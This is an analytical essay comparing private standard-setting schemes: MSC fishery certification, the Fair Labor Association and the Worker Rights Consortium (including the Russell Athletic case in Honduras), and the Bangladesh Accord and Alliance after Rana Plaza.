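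Pressure on retailers may do more. *Scientists Urge Consumers to Stop Buying Products Made From Antarctic Krill* (Tomassoni, October 2026) reported a call for a global boycott when major retailers were already withdrawing krill products. Krill had been MSC-certified for 16 years, but those retailers no longer considered the certificate sufficient.

### Alaska, Iceland and the buyers

Buyers also decided what became of the rival labels. Alaska's seafood marketing body, which the state and the industry run together, launched a scheme called Responsible Fisheries Management around 2010. In 2012, most of the large salmon processors announced that they would stop supporting MSC certification. Many in the industry considered Alaska's name enough proof of good management and disliked paying for an outside label that competed with it.

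Walmart's buying policy then threatened to shut out Alaskan salmon that lacked the MSC's label. Alaskan politicians protested, and in 2014 the company agreed to accept other evidence of sustainability. European buyers were harder to persuade, and the large processors asked to rejoin the MSC certificate in 2015. Alaska's salmon fishery began its fifth MSC assessment in 2022, according to the MSC's *Alaska Salmon Fishery Recommended for Recertification Following Objections*.

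Iceland's fishing industry created a similar national label, which covered cod from 2010. Icelandic companies later sought MSC certificates too, since some foreign customers wanted them. In both places the local label survived but did not replace the MSC's, because exporters needed the certificates their most demanding customers asked for.

In 2013 seafood companies, environmental groups and public agencies formed the Global Sustainable Seafood Initiative, which checks labels against a common benchmark. It recognised the Alaskan and Icelandic schemes in 2016 and the MSC in 2017. A retailer that asks only for a recognised label can now treat all three alike, so a scheme gains much less from having a stricter standard. The MSC has cited the benchmark as evidence that an older version of its standard is still good enough.

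### Do certified stocks do better?

*Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers* (2012) compared 45 certified fish stocks with 179 uncertified ones. It found that 74% of the certified stocks were above the size that supports the largest sustainable catch, against 44% of the others. Six of its 22 contributors were MSC employees, and three more advised the MSC without pay. Gutiérrez, Valencia and colleagues disclosed these ties more fully in *Correction* (2019).

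Independent critics reached similar numbers but described them differently. The fisheries scientist Rainer Froese and the law professor Alexander Proelss found that 31% of certified stocks were below the same size and called them overfished. MSC staff replied that "overfished" normally means a stock below about half that size. The disagreement was largely about the definition, which matters to shoppers who assume that a "sustainable" stock needs no rebuilding.

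Neither study shows that the label improved fish stocks, because well-managed fisheries are the most likely to pass, the same selection problem as with Chilean forests. *The MSC experience* (Agnew, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2014) describes the standard as a market incentive to improve. But a 2011 study that the MSC commissioned from MRAG, one of its certifiers, found little net change after certification. Stock health scores rose from below 80 to 80 or more in 9% of fisheries and fell below 80 in another 9%, which MRAG attributed to revised assessment methods. Most of the potential for change seemed to come before certification, when fisheries prepared to meet the minimum requirements. If that is right, critics have more to gain from getting the standard raised than from contesting one certificate at a time.

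### Campaigns to change the standard

Two kinds of swordfishing in Canada show why campaigners wanted changes that objections could not deliver. Harpoon boats catch one swordfish at a time and nothing else. Longline boats, which trail thousands of baited hooks, caught about 20,000 swordfish a year along with roughly 100,000 sharks and 1,200 loggerhead turtles. Both won certificates and can use the same label, so harpoon fishers lost the advantage they had hoped it would bring.

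Boats in the Pacific skipjack tuna fishery could use a certified and an uncertified method on the same trip. Tuna caught by setting nets around free-swimming schools qualified for the label, but tuna caught around floating devices, which also attract sharks and young tuna, did not. On The Hook, a coalition of campaigners, academics and businesses, formed in 2017 to oppose this arrangement, which let a boat profit from the label while continuing the practice that the label excluded. The following year the MSC agreed to phase out the arrangement and require a boat's whole catch of the same stock on a trip to qualify. On The Hook had no vote, and its success was close to what Gamson calls preemption, although the MSC was already facing complaints from others.

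A larger coalition, Make Stewardship Count, now with more than 90 organisations and experts, pressed for stronger protection of sharks and other marine life. The 2022 standard, known as Version 3, included a new policy against shark finning, the practice of cutting off fins and discarding the body. It also strengthened rules on endangered species, lost fishing gear and monitoring on the high seas. The coalition had criticised the draft as too weak, and On The Hook still thought the new standard was far too weak, according to SeafoodSource's *Multiple groups call newest Marine Stewardship Council standards too lax*. Over 1,000 stakeholders were consulted, so the changes cannot be credited to any single campaign.

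Most fisheries have not had to follow the new requirements. In January 2024 the MSC let certified fisheries keep using the previous version, 2.01, until 2030, because the new requirements needed more testing. The MSC's chair, Giles Bolton, said the delay was necessary to ensure that fisheries could apply the standard in practice. The SeaChoice coalition said in *New MSC standard delayed* that it was "incredibly disappointed". SeaChoice was now defending a standard it had criticised, and it had no vote on the delay.

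A corrected Version 3.1 followed in June 2024. In June 2025 the MSC widened the revision and postponed publication by another six months. On 8 October 2026 it opened a consultation on the full set of changes, which closes on 8 December. The changes cover the treatment of endangered species and the evidence that fisheries must supply, so some of what the campaigners won in 2022 is open to negotiation again. The MSC's *Fisheries Program Revisions* says that fishery assessors, fishing representatives and environmental groups are helping to develop and test the changes, partly through mock assessments of real fisheries.

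The MSC expects to publish Version 4 in September 2027 and bring it into force in early 2028. Fisheries that already hold certificates will not have to meet it until their next reassessment. The krill fishery's new certificate runs until November 2031, so it might not have to meet the stronger rules until almost a decade after the trustees approved them.

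## Sweatshop monitoring: the Fair Labor Association and the Worker Rights Consortium

Unions and campaigners left a clothing scheme that they thought demanded too little of companies, and they helped to build a stricter monitor. This differs from forestry, where industry built the rival schemes because it thought the Forest Stewardship Council was too strict. For several years the Fair Labor Association and the Worker Rights Consortium investigated the same company in Honduras, so what each found and what happened next can be compared.

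### A partnership in place of a bill

In August 1995 Americans learned that a garment factory in California had kept more than 70 workers behind barbed wire, in conditions close to slavery. Soon after, campaigners linked a clothing line named after the television host Kathie Lee Gifford to sweatshops. A year after the California case, Clinton (1996), in *Remarks Announcing Measures To Improve Working Conditions in the Apparel Industry*, announced that Nike, Liz Claiborne, L.L. Bean and other companies would work on the problem after meeting unions and consumer, human rights and religious groups. The companies promised to secure decent working conditions and find ways to inform shoppers, and the president gave them six months to report back.

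This group, the Apparel Industry Partnership, was an alternative to trying to pass a law. An official said in an April 1997 White House briefing, published by the American Presidency Project, that a bill would have set the same companies and unions against each other in "a pitched battle". Republicans controlled Congress, so a strong bill was unlikely to pass, and the unions probably gave up little by negotiating.

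The Partnership agreed on a workplace code in April 1997. It banned forced and child labour, normally limited the working week to 60 hours and recognised workers' right to form unions. Members found it harder to agree on enforcement. According to the United Methodist News Service's *Partnership agreement falters on wage issue* (1998), official talks stalled in the spring of 1998. Four clothing and shoe companies, a business association and four non-profits, together half of the 18 members, then reached a deal through informal conversations. The deal, announced in early November, created the Fair Labor Association (FLA).

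### What the agreement left out

The unions wanted a living wage, enough to meet a family's basic needs. The Apparel Industry Partnership's *Fair Labor Association Charter Document* (1999), an amended version of the agreement, required factories to pay only the legal minimum or the industry's prevailing wage, whichever was higher. The charter added a request that the US Department of Labor study how wages compared with basic needs, but it did not commit companies to act on the results.

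The code's promise on unions meant little in China, where the law does not allow independent ones. Anner (2012), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights*, reports that unions and non-profits proposed warning such governments that there could be consequences if they took no steps to respect workers' rights. The companies threatened to leave, and the proposal failed. Under the charter, companies were instead expected to use factory owners who would not ask the authorities to stop workers from organising. The clothing workers' union, UNITE, remarked that this presumably meant "you can let the army in the door, but you can't call them".

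Companies had to give the FLA's director the name and address of every factory, but the director had to keep the list secret. A local union therefore could not look up whether a factory supplied Nike or check an auditor's account of the factory.

Each company also chose and paid its own monitor from those the FLA had accredited. Monitors would inspect 30% of a company's factories during the first two or three years and then 10% a year, a rate the FLA could lower to 5%. The 5% rate explains UNITE's complaint that up to 95% of factories could escape inspection, though that figure applies to a single year.

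The voting rules made these gaps hard to close later. The board had six company directors, six from labour and non-profit groups, one from the universities and a chair. Changing the code required two-thirds of the company directors and two-thirds of the labour and non-profit directors, so three company directors could block a living wage. Three could also prevent the expulsion of a company. As in the Forest Stewardship Council, the rule favoured those who preferred the existing text, which in 1998 meant the companies.

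### Who left and who stayed

UNITE withdrew on 4 November 1998. The next day the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and the department store workers' union also rejected the agreement (Greenhouse, 1998, *Two more unions reject agreement*). The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a religious group that presses companies on social issues, refused to sign. Its representative, David Schilling, argued that a clean, well-monitored factory is still a sweatshop if its workers cannot live on their pay. He also doubted that workers would confide in a monitor they associated with the company.

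Some critics remained open to the deal. Lenore Miller of the store workers' union told Greenhouse that it was the best such agreement she had seen and that labour might still join. Schilling's group stayed in the Partnership and said it would try to strengthen the agreement.

Four non-profits signed: the National Consumers League, the International Labor Rights Fund and two human rights organisations, the Lawyers Committee and the Robert F. Kennedy Memorial Center. The International Labor Rights Fund (1998) explained its decision most fully. Its board voted narrowly in favour, with its union representatives against. The majority wanted a pro-labour voice in the FLA's governance and hoped the unions might reconsider if the scheme worked. Pharis Harvey, the Fund's director, said the scheme would involve society in improving factories in countries "where neither law nor collective agreements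 are effective".

The two sides disagreed mainly about how much more the companies would have accepted. During the talks, companies had argued that stronger terms would keep out other brands and large retailers such as Walmart. A group that believed this had a good reason to stay, since a modest code covering thousands of factories could help more people than a strong one covering very few. But companies had reason to make the claim whether or not it was true, and the non-profits could not easily check it.

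After the unions left, Roberta Karp of Liz Claiborne, who co-chaired the Partnership, told Greenhouse that the effort would still succeed because the unions had taken part: "Their imprimatur is on the code and the monitoring principles." In Selznick's terms, the companies kept some of the legitimacy they had gained through formal co-optation, even though the unions had given up their seats.

### The Worker Rights Consortium and WRAP

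A new monitor, the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC), then drew support from unions that had left the talks, campaigning groups and, above all, a student organisation called United Students Against Sweatshops. Companies have no seats in the WRC. It invites complaints from workers, investigates them and publishes the results with the factory's name.

The WRC's power comes from university merchandise licences. A company needs a licence to print a university's name or logo on a sweatshirt, and many universities write a labour code into the contract. If the WRC finds that a supplier has broken the code, the university can suspend the licence or decline to renew it. Law of Work's *Report Finds Russell Athletics Closes Factory to Avoid Union* notes that universities joining the WRC must also disclose where their suppliers' factories are, which was one of the things missing from the 1998 agreement.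 The WRC can advise universities but cannot cancel licences itself, so its findings matter only if universities are willing to act on them.

In 2000 a clothing manufacturers' trade association, now called the American Apparel & Footwear Association, provided $1.3 million to start Worldwide Responsible Apparel Production (WRAP), a factory certification programme that companies strongly influenced from the beginning. By 2011 it had the support of 25 trade associations. Anner argues that alternatives such as WRAP gave the FLA's staff a reason to avoid decisions that might drive members away, the same pressure that rival labels put on the Forest Stewardship Council.

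### Russell Athletic in Honduras

The sportswear company Russell Athletic, part of Fruit of the Loom, was an FLA member and made university clothing at its own factories in Honduras. In 2007 it dismissed 145 workers at two plants and called the dismissals economic layoffs. The Worker Rights Consortium (2008) concluded that Russell had fired them for organising. Russell rejected the finding and commissioned an inquiry through the FLA, whose auditor, ALGI, reached the same conclusion. After several universities moved to suspend or end Russell's licences, the company offered all 145 workers their jobs back with back pay and recognised the unions.

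The next year the union at one of these plants, Jerzees de Honduras, began negotiating a first contract. Russell's final offer on basic pay came to raises of 16 cents a day over three years. The union declared an impasse on 3 October 2008, and five days later Russell announced that it would close the factory.

The FLA and the WRC investigated separately:

- For the FLA, the consultant Doug Cahn, a former Reebok executive, examined documents at the company's headquarters in Kentucky and concluded that falling demand for fleece explained the closure.
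- The WRC interviewed 59 workers away from the factory, and three supervisors. They described managers' threats to close the plant because of the union, and the WRC concluded that hostility to the union was a significant factor.
- ALGI, again working for the FLA, found no evidence of anti-union conduct "beyond a shadow of doubt". It had interviewed many of the workers in groups inside the factory, at times with a manager outside the door.

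After ten procedural complaints from labour groups, the FLA commissioned a report from Adrian Goldin, a consultant to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. Goldin criticised ALGI for giving almost no weight to workers' testimony and found that the union's existence and activity had caused the closure "at least to a significant extent". The FLA published his report in January 2009 but still concluded in its own summary that the closure was principally a business matter.

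The monitors were partly applying different tests. Under the standard that the WRC and Goldin used, a company breaks the code if hostility to a union is a significant reason for closing a factory, even if it also has a sound economic reason. The WRC admitted that it could not verify Russell's economic case without full access to company records. *Verification of FLA Action Plan for Russell Corporation* (Holeman 2009) gives that case some support, finding that six of the company's seven remaining Honduran plants had also laid off between 10% and 25% of their workers. But the FLA required workers to prove their employer's motive. It did not apply its own reasonable benchmark, reprinted by Anner, which requires an employer to supply proof when workers dispute the reasons for a closure.

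### Universities end their licences

Russell closed the plant on 30 January 2009, and about 1,400 people lost their jobs. In February the FLA's board gave Goldin's finding more weight but said it could not determine whether anti-union feeling was the primary cause of the closure. Nova (2009), writing to universities as head of the WRC, welcomed the board's statement in *FLA Acknowledges Depth of Evidence Against Russell* and argued that the evidence was very strong because the Goldin and WRC reports agreed. By 25 February, 12 American universities had announced that they would stop ordering from Russell.

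In June, Holeman checked Russell's progress for the FLA. The company had been reading workers a statement about its past mistakes and their right to organise. One 25-minute session spent five minutes on the subject, and a worker there asked "what is a union?" Only six of the dismissed workers had found jobs at the company's other factories. Holeman had to interview workers on site, where managers knew who was talking, and the union had refused to take part. Around the same time, the WRC reported that the company had set up "collective pacts", which resemble company-run unions, in its other Honduran plants.

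On 25 June the FLA put Russell on special review, a 90-day period in which a member must correct its conduct or risk losing its membership. The Maquila Solidarity Network's *Russell Athletic placed under Special Review over labour rights concerns* (2009) notes that the FLA had done this only once before. The FLA told Russell to negotiate in good faith with the union over compensation, rehiring and access to its factories. It later extended the review when both sides asked for more time.

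Students picketed shops that sold Russell's clothes and disrupted a shareholders' meeting of Berkshire Hathaway, Russell's ultimate owner. By November nearly 100 universities had ended their licensing deals with Russell, according to Zagier (2009) of the Associated Press, and Anner puts the number at about 110.

Russell settled that month. According to the Worker Rights Consortium's *WRC Statement on the Agreement Between Russell Athletic/Fruit of the Loom* (2009), the company agreed to open a new factory near the old one, offer jobs to all the former workers, recognise their union and pay into a welfare fund for them. It also agreed to phase out the collective pacts and stay neutral if workers at any of its Honduran plants wanted a union. The WRC called this nationwide agreement with an independent union federation unprecedented in Central America's clothing industry.

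The new factory, Jerzees Nuevo Día, opened in January 2010. Fruit of the Loom closed it in April 2025 and planned to close a second Honduran factory by the end of June, according to the Worker Rights Consortium's *A Leading Garment Brand Exits the High Road* (2025). The company says that having unions at the plants played no part and that it still runs several unionised plants. Evangelina Argueta, who led the original fight for the union federation, told reporters that workers see the closures as union-busting.

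### What 805 audits found and missed

Anner, a labour scholar at Pennsylvania State University, coded all 805 factory audits that the FLA published between 2002 and 2010 to see whether the Russell case was unusual. He expected a body that companies help to run to look hard for breaches that could embarrass them, such as unsafe buildings or unpaid overtime, but to do less about unions, which could raise costs and reduce managers' control.

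Besides the audits, Anner coded 19 complaints from outsiders, such as unions, that the FLA had investigated.

| | Health and safety | Union rights |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violations found in audits | 40% | 5% |
| Share of violations found after outside complaints | 13% | 32% |
| Violations wholly or partly fixed, 2007–2010, by the FLA's count | 79% | 38.5% |

The FLA's auditors recorded no breaches of union rights in Guatemala in those years, although two independent rankings placed the country among the worst offenders. Across countries, the FLA's results correlated only weakly with the two rankings (0.16 and 0.31), while the rankings correlated much more strongly with each other (0.63). When auditors did find a breach, they most often told the factory to write a policy (47% of cases) or hold a training course (27%). Neither remedy is likely to help when a manager has deliberately sacked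 the union's leaders.

These figures are good evidence that the audits missed many breaches, but they do not show how many. The country rankings cover whole economies, while the FLA audited about 120 factories a year. Complainants also choose what to report, as Anner acknowledges, so the 32% does not represent an ordinary factory. The finding that the WRC was six times as likely as the FLA to detect breaches of union rights has a similar problem, because the WRC mostly investigates factories where workers have already complained. The low repair rate is harder to dismiss, since the FLA had an incentive to report success.

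The audits also support the unions' warning about countries that restrict unions. By 2010 China and Vietnam accounted for 55% of the workers in FLA members' supply chains, up from 47% in 2005. According to one 2008 audit, every factory in Vietnam failed the FLA's standard because of national law. The proposed response was for workers to join health and safety committees.

### The FLA's reforms and its standing in 2026

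The FLA had by then corrected some of the faults the unions identified in 1998. It paid for audits of a random sample of factories, so companies no longer chose which ones outsiders saw. It posted the results online, though without the factories' names, and from 2007 it returned to some factories to check whether they had fixed the problems. Universities gained a third of the board seats. Companies still supplied well over half of its funding in 2010, and Apple paid $250,000 in dues after joining.

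The Fair Labor Association (FLA) gained 11 members and worked in 33 countries in 2025, according to its annual report. It accredits companies' labour programmes, and in October 2026 it approved those of Next Level Apparel and Delta Galil. The OECD's *Alignment assessment of the Fair Labor Accreditation for manufacturing* compared only the FLA's written standards with the OECD's own guidance, and those standards were never the FLA's main weakness.

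The FLA now promotes living wages, the demand its founders rejected. In 2024 it renewed an agreement with Global Fashion Agenda, an industry non-profit, to work on better wage systems. It also cooperates with the trade association that paid to start WRAP. In December 2025 both groups welcomed a call by Taiwan's textile federation for mills to pay all the recruitment fees of their foreign migrant workers. This change could spare workers heavy debts. It also fits Anner's account, because it improves their conditions without giving them a union.

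### Did the groups that left gain more?

The groups that left probably gained more on union rights than those that stayed. Without the WRC, the FLA would have had only the Cahn and ALGI reports, and Russell could have shown universities a clean result. *The Victory for Workers' Rights in Honduras*, an account sympathetic to the campaign, calls the FLA the students' "most formidable opponent".

The WRC made only 56 inspections between 2002 and 2010, while the FLA made 805. The FLA's audits recorded more than 5,000 health and safety violations, most of which the WRC would not have found. The FLA may not deserve all the credit, since brands had begun adopting their own codes in the early 1990s and might have hired auditors without it. Neither body had made a living wage the norm.

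The Russell case suggests that the two bodies were more useful together, though they did not depend on each other equally. Because Goldin's report came from inside the FLA, the WRC became much harder to dismiss as biased, as Russell had tried to do in 2007. The FLA's special review gave Russell a deadline and a list of conditions. But the FLA commissioned Goldin only after outsiders complained, and it began the review only after universities had started to leave.

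The value of a seat on the FLA's board is harder to judge. Anner credits Lynda Yanz of the Maquila Solidarity Network, a Canadian labour rights group, with pressing the FLA from within. But he writes that she joined the board in October 2009, four months after the special review began. If so, her group argued for the review before it had a seat, and used its vote mainly to support lifting the review in December, once the union had its agreement.

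Both monitors got most of their leverage in Honduras from the universities' contracts, which covered only clothes with a university's name on them. Most garment workers made other products, and brands did not sign enforceable safety agreements with unions on a large scale until after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013.

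## Factory safety in Bangladesh: the Accord and the Alliance

In May 2013, three weeks after a building full of garment workers collapsed in Bangladesh, dozens of clothing brands signed the Accord, an enforceable safety agreement with unions. Two months later, a group of mostly American companies that had refused to sign it launched the Alliance. The two programmes ran side by side for five years and shared inspection standards and hundreds of suppliers. Few cases offer a closer comparison between a scheme in which workers' representatives held power and one that companies controlled.

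### Rana Plaza and an agreement that two companies had signed

*Five Years After Rana Plaza* (Barrett, Baumann-Pauly and Gu, 2018) describes the collapse of Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building on the outskirts of Dhaka where five garment factories made clothes for Western brands, including Benetton, Primark and Walmart. On 23 April 2013 workers noticed deep cracks in the walls and pillars, an engineer declared the building unsafe, and the police ordered everyone out. The owner insisted that all was well, and factory managers told workers to return the next morning or risk losing their jobs. Shortly before nine the power failed and heavy diesel generators started up on the upper floors, four of which were illegal. The building collapsed, killing 1,134 people and injuring about 2,500.

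Shortly before Rana Plaza collapsed, auditors checked two of its factories, Phantom Apparels and New Wave Style, against the standard of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, one of the schemes that brands used to monitor suppliers. A Primark manager later admitted that the company had never considered the structure of a building to be a risk. It had inspected its supplier's rooms but not the floors above and below.

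After a factory fire killed 21 workers in February 2010, unions and four labour rights groups, including the Worker Rights Consortium, drew up a list of safety measures and then a draft agreement, according to Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013). The agreement needed four large buyers to take effect. PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, signed in March 2012, and the German retailer Tchibo signed six months later. Gap had contributed to the wording in 2011 but announced in October 2012 that it would run its own programme instead. A fire at the Tazreen factory the next month killed 112 people, but still no third company signed.

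Five days after Rana Plaza fell, brands, unions and the ILO met in Geneva and set up a committee to write a joint text, but it could not agree on the main principles. On 5 May the unions and their allies issued their own version and gave companies until 15 May to endorse it. H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothes, announced on 13 May that it would sign, and almost forty other companies followed within days.

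### What companies owed under the Accord

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) gave unions and companies up to three seats each on a steering committee, chaired by a representative of the ILO. The committee decided by majority vote if it could not reach consensus. The four labour rights groups had been full parties to the earlier agreement, with a role in governing it, but they signed the Accord only as witnesses, and unions held all the labour seats. The groups gave up votes in a body they had done much to design, and gained a contract between companies and organisations that could claim to represent workers.

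The Accord worked through the brands' power over their suppliers:

1. Each company gave the programme a list of the factories that made its clothes in Bangladesh.
2. An independent chief inspector, whom the steering committee could not obstruct, had every factory examined.
3. The factory, its workers' representatives and the brands received the report within two weeks, and the public could read it within another few weeks.
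4. The brands had to make the factory carry out the repairs by set dates.
5. If it refused, they had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.

Factories that closed for repairs also had to keep paying their workers for up to six months. Factories could not punish workers who refused, with reasonable justification, to enter an unsafe building.

The companies funded the programme, each paying up to $500,000 a year. Their obligation for repairs was looser. They had to agree terms with their main suppliers that made the work financially feasible, whether through prices, loans, investment or direct payment. They also promised to maintain their orders from these suppliers for two years, provided the business remained commercially viable.

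Unlike earlier codes, the Accord let unions enforce these promises. A union could take a complaint to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide, and then to binding arbitration. A court in the company's home country could enforce the result. By contrast, when workers sued Walmart in California over breaches of its code of conduct, the company argued that the code existed to protect its reputation and that the workers therefore had no standing to sue.

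### The Alliance

Most American retailers objected that the Accord would expose them to open-ended liability. But a University of Michigan committee (2014), deciding what to require of the companies that made the university's branded clothing, concluded that neither fees nor legal concerns were real obstacles to signing either agreement. It noted that some companies had joined both.

On 10 July 2013, 17 retailers, including Walmart, Gap and Target, announced the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety with $42 million in funding (The Washington Times, 2013). Two former senators had led the talks under the auspices of the Bipartisan Policy Center in Washington. The centre received money from Walmart, according to The Nation's *Think Tank Releasing Rival Bangladesh Safety Accord Receives Funds From Walmart*, so its involvement may have made the plan look more independent than it was. The main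 American union federations condemned the plan as the product of a closed process.

*When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) compared the two programmes through 69 interviews and factory visits between 2013 and 2015. The table lists the main design differences.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | About 220, mostly European | 29, all but one North American |
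| Unions | Half of the steering committee | Advisory labour committee only |
| Chair | The ILO | Elected independent chair |
| What a company could be forced to do | Meet all its obligations, through arbitration | Pay its fees |
| Minimum commitment | Five years | Two years |
| Orders from Bangladesh | Maintain for two years | No commitment |
| Maximum fee | $500,000 a year | $1 million a year |
| Inspection reports | Public | Public |
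| Pay when a factory closed | From the employer | Two months from the Alliance, two from the employer |
| Complaints | Formal cases, which unions could bring | Telephone helpline |

The Alliance's labour committee was a clear case of Selznick's formal co-optation. IndustriALL, the global union for manufacturing workers, and the International Trade Union Confederation both made clear that they expected their affiliates to decline seats on the committee. The Alliance filled the seats with other unions, some of them affiliated with a Marxist-Leninist federation. These unions did win a rule against reprisals, which the Alliance added at their request nine months after its launch. The rule protected workers who faced "imminent and serious danger", a stricter test than the Accord's, and let each brand decide whether to drop a factory that broke it.

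### Repairs and accidents

Barrett and colleagues, at New York University's business school, put the two programmes' results side by side in April 2018.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Factories inspected | 2,022 | 836 |
| Factories still under supervision | 1,631 | 666 |
| Hazards repaired | 85% | 88% |
| Factories that had finished the repairs first required | 127 (8%) | 330 (about half) |
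| Factories dropped for failing to repair | 96 | 168 |

By these measures the Alliance, the voluntary programme, did at least as well as the Accord. It dropped one in five of the factories it had inspected, while the Accord dropped about one in twenty. In its last report, summarised in Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*, the Alliance reported a repair rate of 93% and counted 428 factories as finished. Its director, Jim Moriarty, called the progress unprecedented. The Accord's director, Rob Wayss, acknowledged that its unfinished work included expensive items such as sprinklers and structural reinforcement.

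The repair rates somewhat overstate the Alliance's progress relative to the Accord's. Both rates cover only active factories, so dropping a factory that had repaired little raised the average, and the Alliance dropped a far larger share of its factories. It also counted a factory as finished at "substantial completion", which may be a looser test than the Accord's. About half of its factories also supplied Accord brands. When a factory that sold to both H&M and Walmart installed a fire door, both programmes could record the repair, and nobody can tell which customer's pressure produced it.

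Donaghey and Reinecke think that the overlap between the two programs, and public comparison of them, pushed the Alliance to raise its standards. The Accord had set a high standard for inspections and openness, and the Alliance had to match much of it to be credible. The two agreed on common standards with the ILO's help and accepted each other's inspections. Competition between forestry labels had a weaker effect, since the American industry's standard tightened more slowly than the Forest Stewardship Council's. In Bangladesh, a factory with customers in both groups could hardly follow two sets of engineering rules, and unions and students repeatedly called on Alliance companies to sign the Accord. If this explanation is right, the unions that refused to join the Alliance deserve part of the credit for its good results.

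The better comparison is with factories that supplied neither group's members. The Bangladeshi government was responsible for these factories, with support from the ILO. By early 2018 it was following up 754 of them, and only 21 (3%) had completed their repairs. These factories were poorer on average and had no large Western customer to lose, so the gap does not measure the programmes' effect exactly. But it is wide enough to suggest that most Accord and Alliance factories would have repaired much less without outside pressure.

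Serious accidents also became rarer. In 2013, 17 accidents killed at least five people or injured at least ten, and in each of the next four years there were between two and five. But in July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory covered by the Accord, and killed 13 workers. The Accord had checked whether boilers were walled off from workers, but had not inspected the boilers themselves.

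Factory owners paid for most of the repairs. The Accord put the average cost at about $250,000 a factory, and it had arranged help from buyers at only about 100 factories. C&A, a retailer based in Belgium, paid directly at two of its suppliers and offered better terms to others, and its suppliers reached a repair rate of 92%. Other brands kept pressing for lower prices, and the price of men's cotton trousers fell by 13% in the five years after the collapse. The Accord's clause on affordable repairs gave unions a legal argument against this pressure but did not end it.

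### Complaints and lost wages

The two programmes differed more in how they treated workers. The Alliance's helpline received 98,580 calls between July 2014 and October 2016, about a fifth of them on safety, including reports of locked exits and cracked walls. Workers could call anonymously and did not need a union. Under the Accord, workers or unions filed a case, the Accord investigated, and the factory had to follow its decision or lose its customers. The Accord had received only 67 complaints by October 2016.

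Two of those cases show what a formal complaint could achieve. At Dress and Dismatic, a Dhaka factory, managers forced nine union members to resign after the union had reported that the building was overloaded. The Accord investigated for six months and ordered the factory to reinstate them with back pay, which it did in December 2015. At BEO Apparel, a supplier to the German discounter Lidl, managers sacked 48 workers who had attended a meeting called by the Accord. When Accord negotiators visited in February 2015, they saw attackers beat the union's general secretary with sticks and iron bars. The owner then closed the factory, and the workers received severance pay but did not get their jobs back.

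The Alliance was also quicker to help workers whose factories closed. It paid two months' wages from its own fund, often within days. The Accord insisted that employers pay, on the principle that owners must not abandon their legal duties. Donaghey and Reinecke followed eight permanent closures. Workers received everything they were owed in one and two to three months' pay in three, while the other four were still unsettled. Some trade unionists whose organisations had signed the Accord preferred the Alliance's speed.

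Donaghey and Reinecke conclude that the Alliance solved problems for workers, while the Accord helped them solve problems themselves. Accord staff trained union leaders to take part in inspections and intervened when managers shut them out. Donaghey and Reinecke describe how much it meant to workers to see a union president walk through a factory beside the inspectors. But there is little evidence of a lasting effect. When the programmes began, only 65 of about 1,500 Accord factories had a registered union, and in 2015 the government rejected 73% of applications to register new ones. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) credits the Accord with most of the large improvement in building safety but also finds that union growth had stalled.

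### Two brands in arbitration

Unions twice used arbitration, the Accord's strongest power. In July and October 2016, IndustriALL and UNI, a global union for service workers, began cases against two fashion brands. They alleged that the brands had neither made their suppliers repair hazards on time nor ensured that the suppliers could afford the repairs, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018).

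The brands argued that the tribunal should not hear the claims. The tribunal rejected that objection in September 2017 and later ordered both sides to hand over documents. The first brand settled in December and the second in January 2018, two months before the hearing (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, 2018). Together they paid more than $2.3 million towards repairs, enough for about nine factories at the Accord's average cost.

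The tribunal never ruled on whether the brands had broken the agreement, so the cases set no precedent on how much help a brand owes its suppliers. It also kept the brands' names secret, even after the settlements. Shoppers therefore could not punish the two companies, although every other signatory learned that the unions were prepared to sue. The cases took about two years. The unions had to pay €150,000 in initial deposits and agreed to pay half of the tribunal's costs, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018) and its account of the deposits. A large American law firm represented them without charge. A small civil society group with the same contractual rights might not have been able to enforce them.

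### From Bangladesh to Pakistan

When the Alliance closed in December 2018, it handed the monitoring of its factories to the government's inspection department and its helpline to a local organisation. Unions and brands had signed a new Accord to run from June 2018 to May 2021 because they doubted the state was ready. Bangladeshi factory owners, who had no seats on the Accord's steering committee, wanted it to end. The president of their trade association told Barrett and colleagues that the foreign programmes were "unnecessarily disturbing us". The country's High Court ordered the Accord to stop work by the end of November 2018.

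The Accord won more time and then reached a compromise, under which a new Bangladeshi body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the Accord's inspections, training and complaints handling in June 2020. Factory owners, brands and unions each hold a third of the council's board. Excluding the owners had made the Accord harder to obstruct but left it without a powerful local defender. The new board gave them seats and cut the unions' share of the votes from a half to a third.

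The brands' legal obligations moved to a separate agreement, the International Accord, which took effect in September 2021. It had 77 signatories in its first days, including H&M, Inditex and American Eagle, according to Fibre2Fashion's *77 brands commit to garment workers safety with International Accord* (2021). The International Accord (2026) announced in September that 300 brands had signed, the most for any version of the agreement. They buy from more than 2,000 factories with 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan. Unions and brands renewed the agreement in 2023 for three years, with an automatic extension for three more.

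The Pakistani programme began in 2023, about ten years after a fire at a Karachi garment factory killed more than 250 people. Pilot inspections at seven factories found that none had adequate fire exits, according to The News' *129 global brands and retailers have joined Pakistan Accord*. More than 140 brands have since joined, and Just Style reports that the programme will run until the end of 2029.

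### Could unions win such an agreement elsewhere?

The Accord clearly would not have been signed when it was without the Rana Plaza disaster. Unions had offered companies much the same terms for more than a year, but only two had signed, even after three deadly fires between 2010 and 2012. Rana Plaza would probably have led to a weaker agreement, though, if the unions had not prepared a text. Companies looking for a quick response found one that labour groups had already negotiated with PVH and Tchibo, and a ten-day deadline left little time to propose an alternative. Other groups can also write the clauses they want, persuade one or two companies to accept them, and keep the text up to date until an event makes the rest willing to sign.

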